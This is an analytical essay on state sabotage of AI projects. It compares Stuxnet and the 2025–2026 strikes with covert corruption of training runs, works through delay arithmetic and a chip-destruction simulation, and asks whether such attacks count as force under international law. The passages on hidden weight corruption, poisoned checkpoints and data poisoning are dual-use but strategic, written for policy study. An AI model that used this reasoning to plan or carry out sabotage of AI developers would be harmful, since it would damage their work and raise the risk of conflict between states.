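Bombs do much more damage than Stuxnet did, but they may not delay enrichment for proportionally longer. In 2012 Jones estimated that Iran could recover from a single air strike on Natanz in four to six months. The bombs would stop the whole plant by cutting pipes and power, but most of its 50 or so cascades would survive, and Iran could repair the connections within a few months. It could also salvage undamaged centrifuges from the cascades that were hit and use them to build new cascades. The enriched uranium would be even harder to destroy because the entire stock, by Jones's calculation, had a volume of less than a cubic yard.

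His estimate was a forecast, and the American and Israeli attacks of June 2025 were much heavier than the single strike he had in mind. Still, the first assessments of those attacks differed almost as widely as the estimates for Stuxnet. A leaked preliminary report from the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months. In early July the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, put it at one to two years, probably closer to two. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could have a few cascades enriching again within months.

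Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions of recovery, as it did with Stuxnet. Running a few cascades is much easier than rebuilding an industry, just as adding to the stockpile at Natanz was different from expanding the plant. Any surviving stock of enriched uranium also matters more than it did in 2010. Before the strikes Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, which is most of the way to weapons grade, and in the months afterwards inspectors could not verify where it was.

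The loss of inspection makes the effects of bombing harder to measure than those of Stuxnet. In 2010 inspectors were still counting centrifuges in the cascade hall. They could see that A26 was having problems, though not the malware itself, and only their figures allow people outside Iran to test claims about the delay. A state that bombs a plant may know exactly which buildings it hit but have little idea how soon enrichment will resume.

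Early estimates of the delay from the bombing overlap with those for Stuxnet, from a few months to about two years. This is weak evidence that the two did equal harm, because estimating the bombing's effect required predicting how Iran would rebuild, whereas most of the Stuxnet estimates were made after Iran had replaced its machines.

### Records that would settle it

Iran's maintenance logs would be the most useful evidence. The speed attack ran for less than an hour every 27 days or so. If the logs showed when each centrifuge failed, failures caused by Stuxnet should cluster at those intervals, while ordinary breakages would be scattered through the month. Some rotors would have cracked during an attack and failed later, which would blur the pattern, but with 1,000 machines it should still be visible.

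Copies of the controllers' programs, or a list of the frequency converters in each module, would show where Stuxnet could have attacked. Analysts could compare infected cascades with clean ones of the same age to separate the malware's effect from the effects of bad design or poor parts. The attackers may have some of this information from the malware's reports and from intercepts.

These records could establish how many centrifuges Stuxnet broke. Converting that number into months of delay would also require Iran's plans from early 2009, including the dates on which it meant to start the remaining cascades in A26 and all of A28. Minutes from any meeting where managers decided to leave those cascades idle would be even more useful, because they could show the reason. Stuxnet caused most of the delay if the managers were waiting for an explanation of the failures, but not if they were waiting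 for parts or had sent their best people to Fordow.

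## How long a similar attack would delay an AI project

An AI developer could measure the delay from sabotage fairly accurately because it knows when it expects a training run to finish, whereas outsiders had to guess at Iran's plans. Nobody has yet reported such an attack on an AI project. Barnett and Scher list the effectiveness of sabotage and the time needed to build an AI data centre as open research questions. For now, an estimate has to rely on arithmetic, simulation and what happened to the data centres that Iran and Ukraine attacked with drones in 2026.

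### The parts of a delay

After an attack on a training run, engineers have to find out what went wrong and repair it. They then have to repeat whatever work the attack spoiled, though extra chips may let them do it faster. So:

delay = time to diagnose and repair + time to repeat the spoiled work − time saved by extra chips

The estimated delay includes the time needed to redo the weeks of work in which the model was going wrong. Adding those weeks as well would count the same loss twice.

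How much work the developer has to repeat depends on its checkpoints. Training may pause for each save, so saving too often wastes time, but saving too seldom means losing more work in each crash. If a save takes time *C* and crashes come on average *M* apart, the interval that wastes the least time is roughly √(2*CM*), a rule John Young published in 1974. Meta's Llama 3 run was interrupted about once every three hours. If each save took half a minute (an invented figure), the rule would give a checkpoint about every 13 minutes, and an average crash would destroy about seven minutes of work.

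Ordinary breakdowns have therefore made developers good at recovering from sudden failures. But a checkpoint saves any damage along with the model. If a saboteur has been corrupting the weights for a month, every checkpoint from that month is bad, and the developer has to go back to an older one.

### An invented example, worked twice

Suppose a training run should take 90 days. All the numbers here are made up to show the arithmetic.

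In the first version, hackers shut down the cooling on day 60. The chips overheat and stop, and the engineers notice within minutes. They spend two days clearing malware from the cooling controllers and checking the equipment, then restart from a checkpoint saved 13 minutes before the chips stopped. The run finishes on day 92.

In the second version, malware starts corrupting the calculations on day 30, subtly enough that nobody notices until day 60. The engineers stop the run and spend ten days finding the cause and the last good checkpoint, which is from day 30. They then have to repeat 30 days of training, so the run finishes on day 130.

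If the developer restarts that second run with a quarter more chips and training speeds up by a quarter, the remaining 60 days of work take 48 days. The run then finishes on day 118.

| | Obvious failure | Hidden damage | Hidden damage, with extra chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and repair | 2 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| Repeating spoiled work | 13 minutes | 30 days | 30 days |
| Saved by extra chips | none | none | 12 days |
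| Delay | 2 days | 40 days | 28 days |

The saving in the last column is optimistic. Adding chips rarely speeds up training proportionally, and the developer would probably have to take the chips from its experiments or paying customers, so some of the delay would move to other work.

The delay depends most on how soon somebody notices the damage. If the engineers had caught it after a week, they would have lost 17 days instead of 40. The delay also depends on whether they can tell which checkpoints are good. If the damage affected everything after a certain date, they could find the last good checkpoint by testing the middle one of the suspect period and repeatedly halving the range. Five tests would be enough to search 30 daily checkpoints. Intermittent damage would make this much less reliable, because a bad checkpoint might pass the test. A developer that had deleted its old checkpoints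 to save storage, or no longer trusted any of them, would have to start over and lose 70 days.

The delay to the whole project could be shorter than the delay to the run. The chips could do other work during the diagnosis if the engineers trusted them enough. Researchers would also have learned something since the run began, so the repeated part might be better than the original would have been.

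### A simulation of destroyed chips

*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, a quantitative model from 2026, simulates a much more violent attack that physically destroys AI chips. It estimates how long this would delay the victim in reaching a given level of AI, up to superintelligence.

The simulation starts from a forecast of the world's computing power and uses Epoch AI's data to divide it among countries. China's share falls from about 14 percent to 9 percent by the date of the attack, because the author assumes that other governments will partly block China from importing, smuggling or remotely using foreign chips. The simulation also includes software improvements, which let the same chips train a stronger model, and assumes that developers make them faster when they have more computing power. An attack removes chips from the forecast, and the delay is how much later the victim reaches the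 target than it would have without the attack.

Destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's existing chips makes little difference, because so many new ones are on the way. Suppose a country's stock of chips doubles every year and an attack destroys 90 percent of it. If the factories keep delivering on schedule, after two years the country will have 3.1 times its original stock instead of 4 times, which puts it four or five months behind.

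Destroying the factories that make and package advanced chips works much better. The longest delay is nearly ten times as long, since most of the chips that will matter have not been made yet. But the attack has to come early, because by the time AI is powerful enough to alarm a rival government, the developer will already have most of the chips it needs. Attacking data centres and factories together would still work later. The attacker does best if it also keeps destroying 90 percent of each month's new chips indefinitely.

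Even then, no scenario gave a delay of more than three years for an attack in the last year before superintelligence. The author also expects a serious attack to involve several dozen sites, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons.

The victim can recover much of the loss by pooling its surviving chips. In the simulation, its government gives the leading AI company 90 percent of these chips and of all new ones, and the company uses them only for research. This nearly cancels the delay from a combined attack on data centres and factories. After an attack on the factories alone, the leading company can end up with more computing power than it would have had without the attack.

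These results come from a simulation, and some of its assumptions favour the victim. It assumes the victim keeps building new data centres on schedule, although the author accepts that investors and insurers might be reluctant to back sites that could be bombed. It also assumes that AI speeds up AI research so sharply towards the end that better software makes up for missing chips. If that acceleration is weaker in reality, the delays could be longer. The three-year limit is therefore a rough guide, rather than a maximum, for what bombing could achieve against a determined rival.

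### Why hidden sabotage should usually cost less

After covert sabotage, the developer still has all its chips, so it can restart as soon as it trusts them, without waiting for replacements. In the worst case of the invented example, the developer would discover the damage on the last day and have no usable checkpoint. The delay would then be 100 days, including ten for diagnosis, or about a tenth of the longest delay in the simulation.

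That limit applies to one attack on one run. If the engineers never found the cause, the attacker could spoil the next run too, and three spoiled runs of 90 days each would delay the project by about nine months. But after each failure, the engineers would have more reason to suspect sabotage and more results to compare.

A damaged model could also harm later ones, because developers use existing models to write code, produce training data and grade new models' answers. If a damaged model passed its tests and went into use, some of its faults might reach later models, and the developer might have to redo a good deal of work outside the original training run. It is unclear how far such faults would spread. Small, random errors would probably matter little, but an attacker would try to cause more harmful ones.

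Discovering an attack might cause more delay than the damage itself. An AI company that found malware in one cluster might stop all its training runs until it had checked every cluster, much as the Iranians reportedly shut down whole cascades. If the checks took a month, even projects the attackers had never touched would be delayed by a month.

Hidden sabotage has one more advantage over bombing. Everyone would know about a bombed data centre, and the government might respond by pooling the country's chips, which erased most of the delay in the simulation. A company that believes it has had a disappointing training run will not get that kind of help and probably would not ask for it.

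A single covert attack would probably delay a leading developer by a few days to three months. The delay could be longer if the attackers stayed hidden through several runs.

### What Amazon and Yandex lost

In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, the strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. In September, Amazon told customers that it could not restore data they kept only at certain sites. Most customers had already resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

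The accounts differ on how much Amazon permanently lost. The Council refers to two facilities. In the explainer *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*, the independent Russian news site Meduza lists one "availability zone" in the Emirates and all the zones in Bahrain. A zone is one or more data centres that Amazon runs separately from the rest. In two other Emirati zones, Amazon was still trying to recover data six months after the strikes.

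The attack on Yandex, often called Russia's Google, is more relevant here because the company trained AI models at two of the sites. Ukrainian drones hit three of its six large data centres, in Sasovo, Kaluga and the Vladimir region, on 8, 9 and 11 October. The ones in Sasovo and Vladimir shut down completely. Yandex had regularly practised for the loss of one data centre by switching it off and moving its work to the other five. It had not planned for drones, and after the third strike its cloud service went into emergency mode.

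The first forecasts were pessimistic. On 12 October, Meduza's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drone strikes* (2026) cited industry sources who thought replacing the destroyed equipment could take up to six months. One analyst pointed to a worldwide shortage of AI chips. Four days later, the Council on Foreign Relations predicted that the strikes would set back Russian AI because Yandex's three supercomputers ran on Nvidia's A100 chips, which Russia could not easily replace.

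Yandex did not need to replace them. On 26 October the company said that all three had survived and that it had moved them elsewhere, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Yandex said they would go back to training language models once they were running again. The company is the only source for this, and it has an obvious reason to play down the damage. The Russian newspaper Kommersant wrote only that the company "asserts" it.

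If the statement is true, the chips survived but the work still stopped. According to the Russian trade site ServerNews, two of the supercomputers were in Sasovo. They were still not running 18 days after the strike there. Finding a building, moving the machines and reconnecting them took far longer than restarting from a checkpoint on a working cluster would have.

These machines were also small enough to move. Yandex's *Supercomputers* lists the most powerful one, Chervonenkis, as having 1,592 chips in 199 servers. At the same eight chips per server, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have 12,500 servers, and few other buildings would have enough power and cooling for them. A leading American or Chinese developer that lost a building would have to use chips already installed elsewhere or wait.

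Yandex restored its ordinary services sooner than it could have replaced the equipment. On 29 October, three weeks after the first strike, the newspaper Vedomosti reported that the key functions of all these services were working again. Yandex had managed this partly by moving important systems to reserve sites it had prepared earlier, and the government helped it find more sites. By 10 November it had recovered about 97 percent of its cloud customers' data, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026). The rest was permanently lost, but customers who had turned on automatic backups lost nothing.

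An AI developer's equivalent of those backups would be copies of its checkpoints, training code and data at a second site. Making the copies costs very little compared with a training run. A developer that had them could lose a whole building and still have its model, though it would need other chips to finish training it.

Neither case shows what happens when a developer loses AI chips it cannot replace. Amazon, which has promised to replace its damaged equipment, is one of the world's largest chip buyers and designs some of its own. Russia would have had much more trouble replacing the A100s if they had burned.

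### Whether a few months could be enough

Stuxnet may have delayed Iran by two years, but no rival was about to overtake it. AI developers are competing closely, so a much shorter delay might matter more to them. A defender of MAIM made this argument in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, reasoning that if AI begins to speed up AI research, a small gap in time could become a large gap in capability.

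The arithmetic supports this up to a point. If AI research were moving ten times as fast as it does today, the 28-day delay in the invented example would set the developer back as much as a delay of about nine months would now. The two-day cooling failure would be equivalent to 20 days. An overt attack might then be worth more than it looks, because the developer would be running AI researchers around the clock and would lose their work whenever the building was shut down.

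But faster research would also help the developer recover. Its AI systems could look for the fault, and its training methods might improve so much during the repairs that it would not want to repeat the old run. The attacker would also need to strike within a few particular months, when the developer would probably be guarding its work most closely.

The delay also has to be large compared with the lead. In their 2025 article, Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. A 40-day delay would reduce a six-month lead by a little over a fifth, and the leader would still be well ahead. If the lead were only a month, the same delay would put the attacker in front. The argument about close races therefore holds only when the race is very close, and a government may find it hard to tell whether its race is that close.

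The commenter on their article also counts stealing a model's weights as a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. Someone with enough access to corrupt a training run for a month might well be able to copy the model instead, and a copy could close most of a six-month gap at once. Closing the same gap through delay alone would take four or five attacks like the one in the example, and once the developer's engineers discovered one, they would be looking for the next.

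## Whether such sabotage counts as force under international law

A government that sabotaged a rival's AI project would have to consider what the rival could lawfully do in return. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another, and Article 51 allows a state to defend itself with force if it suffers an armed attack. Most governments that have addressed the point treat an armed attack as a particularly grave use of force. On that view, a state can suffer an illegal use of force and still have no right to respond with force.

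### The Nicaragua test

The Charter defines neither "use of force" nor "armed attack". The International Court of Justice distinguished them in 1986, when it ruled on Nicaragua's complaint that the United States had backed the contra rebels and mined Nicaraguan ports. The court reserved "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force and said that its "scale and effects" set it apart from a mere frontier incident, but set no threshold for either. It found that arming and training the rebels was a use of force, whereas giving them money was only unlawful intervention.

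The United States does not accept the distinction. It holds that any illegal use of force can justify self-defence if the response is necessary and proportionate. *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024), a survey of governments' published positions, found no other state that had publicly applied this view to cyber operations.

### How the Tallinn experts classified Stuxnet

In 2009 NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, the CCDCOE, asked a group of lawyers to work out how existing law applied to cyber operations. Their conclusions became the *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (Schmitt, 2013). The manual extends the court's test to the lower threshold, so a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one.

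Michael Schmitt, who directed the project, told The Washington Times (2013) that the experts all considered Stuxnet an act of force. In their view, any act that damages or destroys objects is clearly a use of force. They disagreed about whether Stuxnet was also an armed attack. Some thought the damage to the centrifuges made it one, unless the attackers could justify it as self-defence against a future attack.

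That split is hard to reconcile with another passage, in which the experts agreed that any use of force that damages or destroys property is grave enough to be an armed attack. But they thought the law was unclear about how much damage is required. The experts who hesitated over Stuxnet may have felt that damage to about a thousand replaceable machines was not enough, though Schmitt does not give their reasons.

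The 2017 edition, *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, added the peacetime law on cyber operations but, according to Schmitt and Pakkam, made no substantive change to the rules on force. Its introduction says that the original group approved the changes to its own text and that the manual expresses only the experts' opinions. Governments, which make international law, are free to disagree with those opinions.

### The eight factors applied to the centrifuges

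The experts listed eight factors that they expected governments to weigh when judging less obvious cases. These factors are predictions, not legal criteria. Schmitt had proposed six of them in 1999.

| Factor | Question | Stuxnet at Natanz |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How much harm did it do? | It probably broke about 1,000 machines but hurt nobody, as far as anyone knows |
| Immediacy | How soon did the harm appear? | Over months |
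| Directness | How short was the chain from act to harm? | Short: the code changed the pressure or speed, and rotors failed |
| Invasiveness | How far did it intrude into secure systems? | Very far, into a guarded plant with no outside connection |
| Measurability | Can anyone count the effects? | Partly: inspectors counted machines, but estimates of the delay vary widely |
| Military character | Were armed forces involved? | Unclear: intelligence agencies reportedly ran it, and Iran called the plant civilian |
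| State involvement | How close was the link to a state? | Very close, if the reporting is right |
| Presumptive legality | Does the law generally allow this kind of act? | No: it does not prohibit spying or propaganda as such, but wrecking another state's equipment is different |

Physical damage is enough by itself to make an operation count as force, unless the damage is trivial. The other seven factors therefore hardly matter for Stuxnet, but they would matter a great deal for an operation that caused no physical damage. If the harm from such an operation were slow and hidden, that would count against calling it force, even though slowness and secrecy make covert sabotage attractive.

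### Competing views of Stuxnet

American legal doctrine strongly supports the view that Stuxnet was an armed attack. In September 2012 Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said that a cyberattack should count as force if it did the kind of physical damage a bomb or missile would. Since the United States also holds that any illegal use of force can justify self-defence, Iran could have claimed a right to respond militarily. The US government therefore has a good reason not to apply its doctrine to Stuxnet in public.

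Even then, an Iranian military response might have been unlawful. Force in self-defence has to be necessary to stop an attack or prevent an imminent one. By the time Iran understood what was happening, it could defend itself by cleaning its computers and blocking the malware's connections, so a missile strike after that would have looked more like retaliation than self-defence.

Farwell and Rohozinski doubted that Stuxnet counted as force. They wrote that the grounds for calling it force were weak if one accepted Iran's account of the damage, and that states had not treated repairable damage without injuries as force. Their example was the thousands of intrusions into US Defense Department networks, which is a poor comparison because probing a network doesn't break machinery. Iran's account also looks much less credible now than it did when they wrote.

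Even if Stuxnet was not a use of force, a lawyer could still call it an unlawful intervention. The International Court of Justice defined intervention as coercion over matters that a state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. From 2006 the UN Security Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment, so the attackers could argue that Iran was not free to decide whether to enrich. But the Council imposed sanctions and did not authorise anyone to break the centrifuges. The Tallinn experts thought that every use of force is coercive and therefore also an intervention, so in their view Stuxnet violated both rules.

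The attackers might instead have argued self-defence, but they would have needed to show that an Iranian armed attack was imminent. That would have been difficult, because Iran had no nuclear weapon and American intelligence had judged in 2007 that it had stopped trying to build one. The International Court of Justice also said in 1986 that a state's failure to report its action to the Security Council may suggest that it did not believe it was acting in self-defence. Neither the United States nor Israel has acknowledged Stuxnet, so neither has reported it.

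Singer (2015), in *Stuxnet and Its Hidden Lessons on the Ethics of Cyberweapons*, was more sympathetic to Stuxnet. He pointed out that Israel dropped sixteen 2,000-pound bombs on an Iraqi nuclear site in 1981 and killed eleven people, whereas Stuxnet broke only centrifuges and did not harm the other computers it infected. That is a good argument that Stuxnet was proportionate and discriminating, but the rules on proportionality and discrimination govern how a state fights, not whether it may use force. The 1981 raid is also a low standard for comparison, since the Security Council unanimously condemned it.

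The remaining defence is that Stuxnet was a countermeasure, an otherwise illegal act that a state commits to make another state stop breaking the law. Iran had violated its nuclear obligations, so there was a breach to respond to. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that countermeasures must not involve force, though a minority would have allowed limited force. The defence therefore works only if the minority is right or Stuxnet was not force.

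### How Iran responded

Iran did not make the legal case open to it. According to Farwell and Rohozinski, its communications minister, Reza Taghipour, said the worm had done no serious damage to government systems, and Iran insisted that no plant had suffered severe disruption. Those statements may have protected the programme's reputation, but they weakened any claim that the harm was grave. Under the Nicaragua judgment, a victim that wants military help from its allies has to declare that it has suffered an armed attack and ask for help.

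Other governments were equally quiet. *Attacking Big Data* (Corn and Jensen, Lieber Institute, 2024) notes that many people consider Stuxnet a use of force but no state has said so. As a result, the best-known case of cyber sabotage has contributed very little to the law. The silence doesn't show that Stuxnet was lawful, since Iran had political reasons to play down the attack and the attackers had obvious reasons to say nothing.

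In 2020 Iran's armed forces published their view of the law. According to Schmitt and Pakkam, the armed forces consider a cyber operation to be force if it causes, or would probably cause, material damage to people or property in a "widespread and grave manner". They say this rule protects vital infrastructure, whether public or private. Stuxnet caused material damage, but Iran would have had to abandon its earlier account to call that damage grave.

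### Lost money, data and function

A spoiled training run breaks no physical object, so a victim that wanted to call it force would have to rely on other kinds of loss. Financial loss is the least promising. When states drafted the UN Charter in 1945, they rejected a proposal to include economic coercion in the ban on force, and they reached the same conclusion when they negotiated a major 1970 UN declaration on relations between states. A trade embargo therefore does not count as force, however much money the target loses.

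Since 2019 some governments have suggested that a cyber operation may count as force even without physical effects. *The Evolution of Cyber Jus ad Bellum Thresholds*, a 2022 Lieber Institute article by Schmitt, quotes several of them. France said in 2019 that such an operation could be force, depending on its origin, its target, the extent of the intrusion and the intended effects. It also said that significant economic damage could even amount to an armed attack. Norway said in 2021 that digital sabotage of banks, power grids or telecommunications might be force. The Netherlands and Denmark say only that they can't rule this out for operations that cause very serious economic harm.

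Several governments also mention lost function. Australia's position, reproduced in CCDCOE's *Use of force*, covers damage to a country's critical infrastructure "and/or functioning". Singapore says a long outage of its critical infrastructure might be an armed attack. Others emphasize physical harm more. The 55 members of the African Union compare cyber operations with conventional violence, and the United States refers to death, injury or significant destruction.

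None of these positions treats the loss of data alone as force. Erasing a model's weights would be easier to call destructive than degrading them, because the loss would be immediate and the developer could say exactly what was missing. But if the developer had a copy elsewhere, the harm might be only the few hours needed to restore them.

Schmitt and Pakkam see a trend towards judging operations by several factors, including those in the manual. Schmitt devised much of that approach and is now one of the main writers documenting its use, so he may be inclined to notice agreement. But the government statements he quotes are real, and they share a concern about harm to a whole society, such as paralysed banks or a long power cut. A company that ends up with a disappointing model suffers a much narrower loss.

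### Burnt-out cooling equipment

If hackers working for a foreign government wrecked the compressors that cool a large data centre, the attack, like Stuxnet, would probably be a use of force because it destroyed machinery. It would not matter that the hackers used code or that a private company owned the equipment.

The legal answer would be less clear if the compressors survived and the attack only interrupted a training run for a couple of days. The Tallinn experts doubted that governments would treat a temporary loss of service as force if it caused mere inconvenience. An attacker might not know beforehand whether the equipment would break, and therefore whether the operation would count as force.

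It is more doubtful that burnt-out compressors would also amount to an armed attack. The experts could not agree on whether the destruction of a thousand centrifuges did, and a data centre might lose only a few dozen large machines. New Zealand's example of an armed attack is disabling a nuclear reactor's cooling, with serious damage and loss of life as a result, and overheated chips pose no comparable danger.

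But the data centre may do more than train AI. The experts agreed that all reasonably foreseeable consequences count, as when people fall ill after an attack on a water purification plant. If hospitals or emergency services relied on the data centre, the attacker might be responsible for deaths it never intended. Customers in other countries might suffer too, and most of the experts thought a third state could also defend itself if the effects on its territory were serious enough.

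Location can also matter. An attack on an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates would first of all be an attack on the Emirates. Whether it was also an armed attack on the United States would depend on factors such as the amount of damage and whether the attacker chose the site because its owner was American. Schmitt reports no clear rule for such cases.

A state that kept attacking could cross the higher threshold gradually. The experts saw grounds for treating a series of related incidents by the same attacker as one armed attack if together they were large enough. This matters for MAIM, which might require repeated attacks on the same project.

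### A silently worse model

Now suppose malware corrupts a training run for a month, and the finished model performs somewhat worse than it should. The equipment is undamaged. The harm appears slowly and reaches the model through thousands of calculations, some of which the engineers might have got wrong anyway. Nobody can measure the loss precisely, because nobody knows how good the model would otherwise have been. The intrusion is deep and a government is behind it, but both are also true of espionage, which states do not treat as force.

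Most of the eight factors therefore count against calling this sabotage a use of force. Corn and Jensen similarly thought that data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from, was unlikely to be a use of force. They were considering how the United States might use it to slow China's AI development, though they say they are not recommending it. Their reasoning should also cover an attack on the calculations, since neither kind of attack causes physical damage.

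The closest analogy in the Tallinn Manual is a cyber operation that makes a major stock exchange crash. Some experts were unwilling to treat financial loss alone as an armed attack, while others thought the catastrophic effects would be enough. Even on the second view, a sabotaged training run would have to cause a national crisis, which it might do if a government already depended on the model for its defence. France says that penetrating military systems to weaken its defences could be force, so sabotaging a military model would be legally riskier than sabotaging a commercial one.

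An operation that isn't force may still be illegal. Corn and Jensen think that corrupting data could be unlawful intervention if the attacker meant to dictate China's choices or deprive it of something international law leaves to its own government. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, is more doubtful, at least about the rule as Britain understands it, because secretly corrupted data leaves a government free to choose its own policy. Corn and Jensen's test seems to fit the sabotage MAIM envisages better, because a rival that made a government's superintelligence project fail would have blocked that government's policy even without changing anyone's mind.

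The victim might also claim that its sovereignty was violated, but governments disagree about what that requires. France and the African Union say that any unauthorised access to computers on a state's territory is enough. Japan and most Western states look for physical damage, lost function or interference with government work. Britain does not accept that a separate rule on sovereignty exists in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided committing itself. Kurosaki points out that a secretly corrupted model does not fit the test used by Japan and most Western states well. One could argue that the model has lost function from the start, but nobody can prove it until the fault appears, perhaps years later.

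Kurosaki thinks the law is moving towards the French and African position, partly because governments now regard AI as vital to their security. Many states endorse that position, but the countries with the most capable hackers still break into one another's networks, and some have obvious reasons to keep the law vague. For now, the United States has no clear legal basis for objecting to an intrusion that secretly degrades an American AI model, because it has not said that such intrusions violate sovereignty.

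### What each side could lawfully do

A government that discovered sabotage of a domestic developer's model probably could not lawfully respond with force. If it could show that the sabotage was unlawful intervention or a violation of sovereignty, it could take countermeasures. Otherwise it would mostly have to rely on unfriendly but legal steps, such as sanctions or expelling diplomats. In either case it would need good evidence of who was responsible. Under the Tallinn Manual, a state must at least make a reasonable judgement about the attacker's identity before using force in self-defence.

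Burning out cooling equipment would be more dangerous, especially at an American data centre. Under its own doctrine, the United States could treat the damage as grounds for self-defence even if other governments thought it too slight. Governments widely accept that a state may answer a cyber armed attack with conventional weapons if that is necessary and proportionate. As with Iran, though, necessity would be hard to show if the operator could end the attack by disconnecting the equipment.

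The attacker would have trouble justifying either operation. Corn and Jensen consider it extremely unlikely that China's development of AI could count as a use of force or an imminent armed attack on the United States, so the United States could not claim self-defence. They also think that developing AI is usually not an unlawful intervention, which rules out most countermeasures. They were writing about AI research in general, and a supporter of MAIM could reply that superintelligence is far more dangerous. But building a dangerous system is different from attacking someone with it, so a state that struck first would have to persuade others that waiting any longer would leave it unable to defend itself.

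Even the threat of an attack may be illegal. The Tallinn experts concluded that a state breaks the UN Charter if it threatens an unlawful use of force, but that silently building the capability is not a threat. A government could therefore violate Article 2(4) just by publicly warning that it would wreck a rival's data centre if the rival's AI project went too far. A warning that it would quietly spoil the next training run would probably be safer legally, because that kind of sabotage is less likely to count as force.
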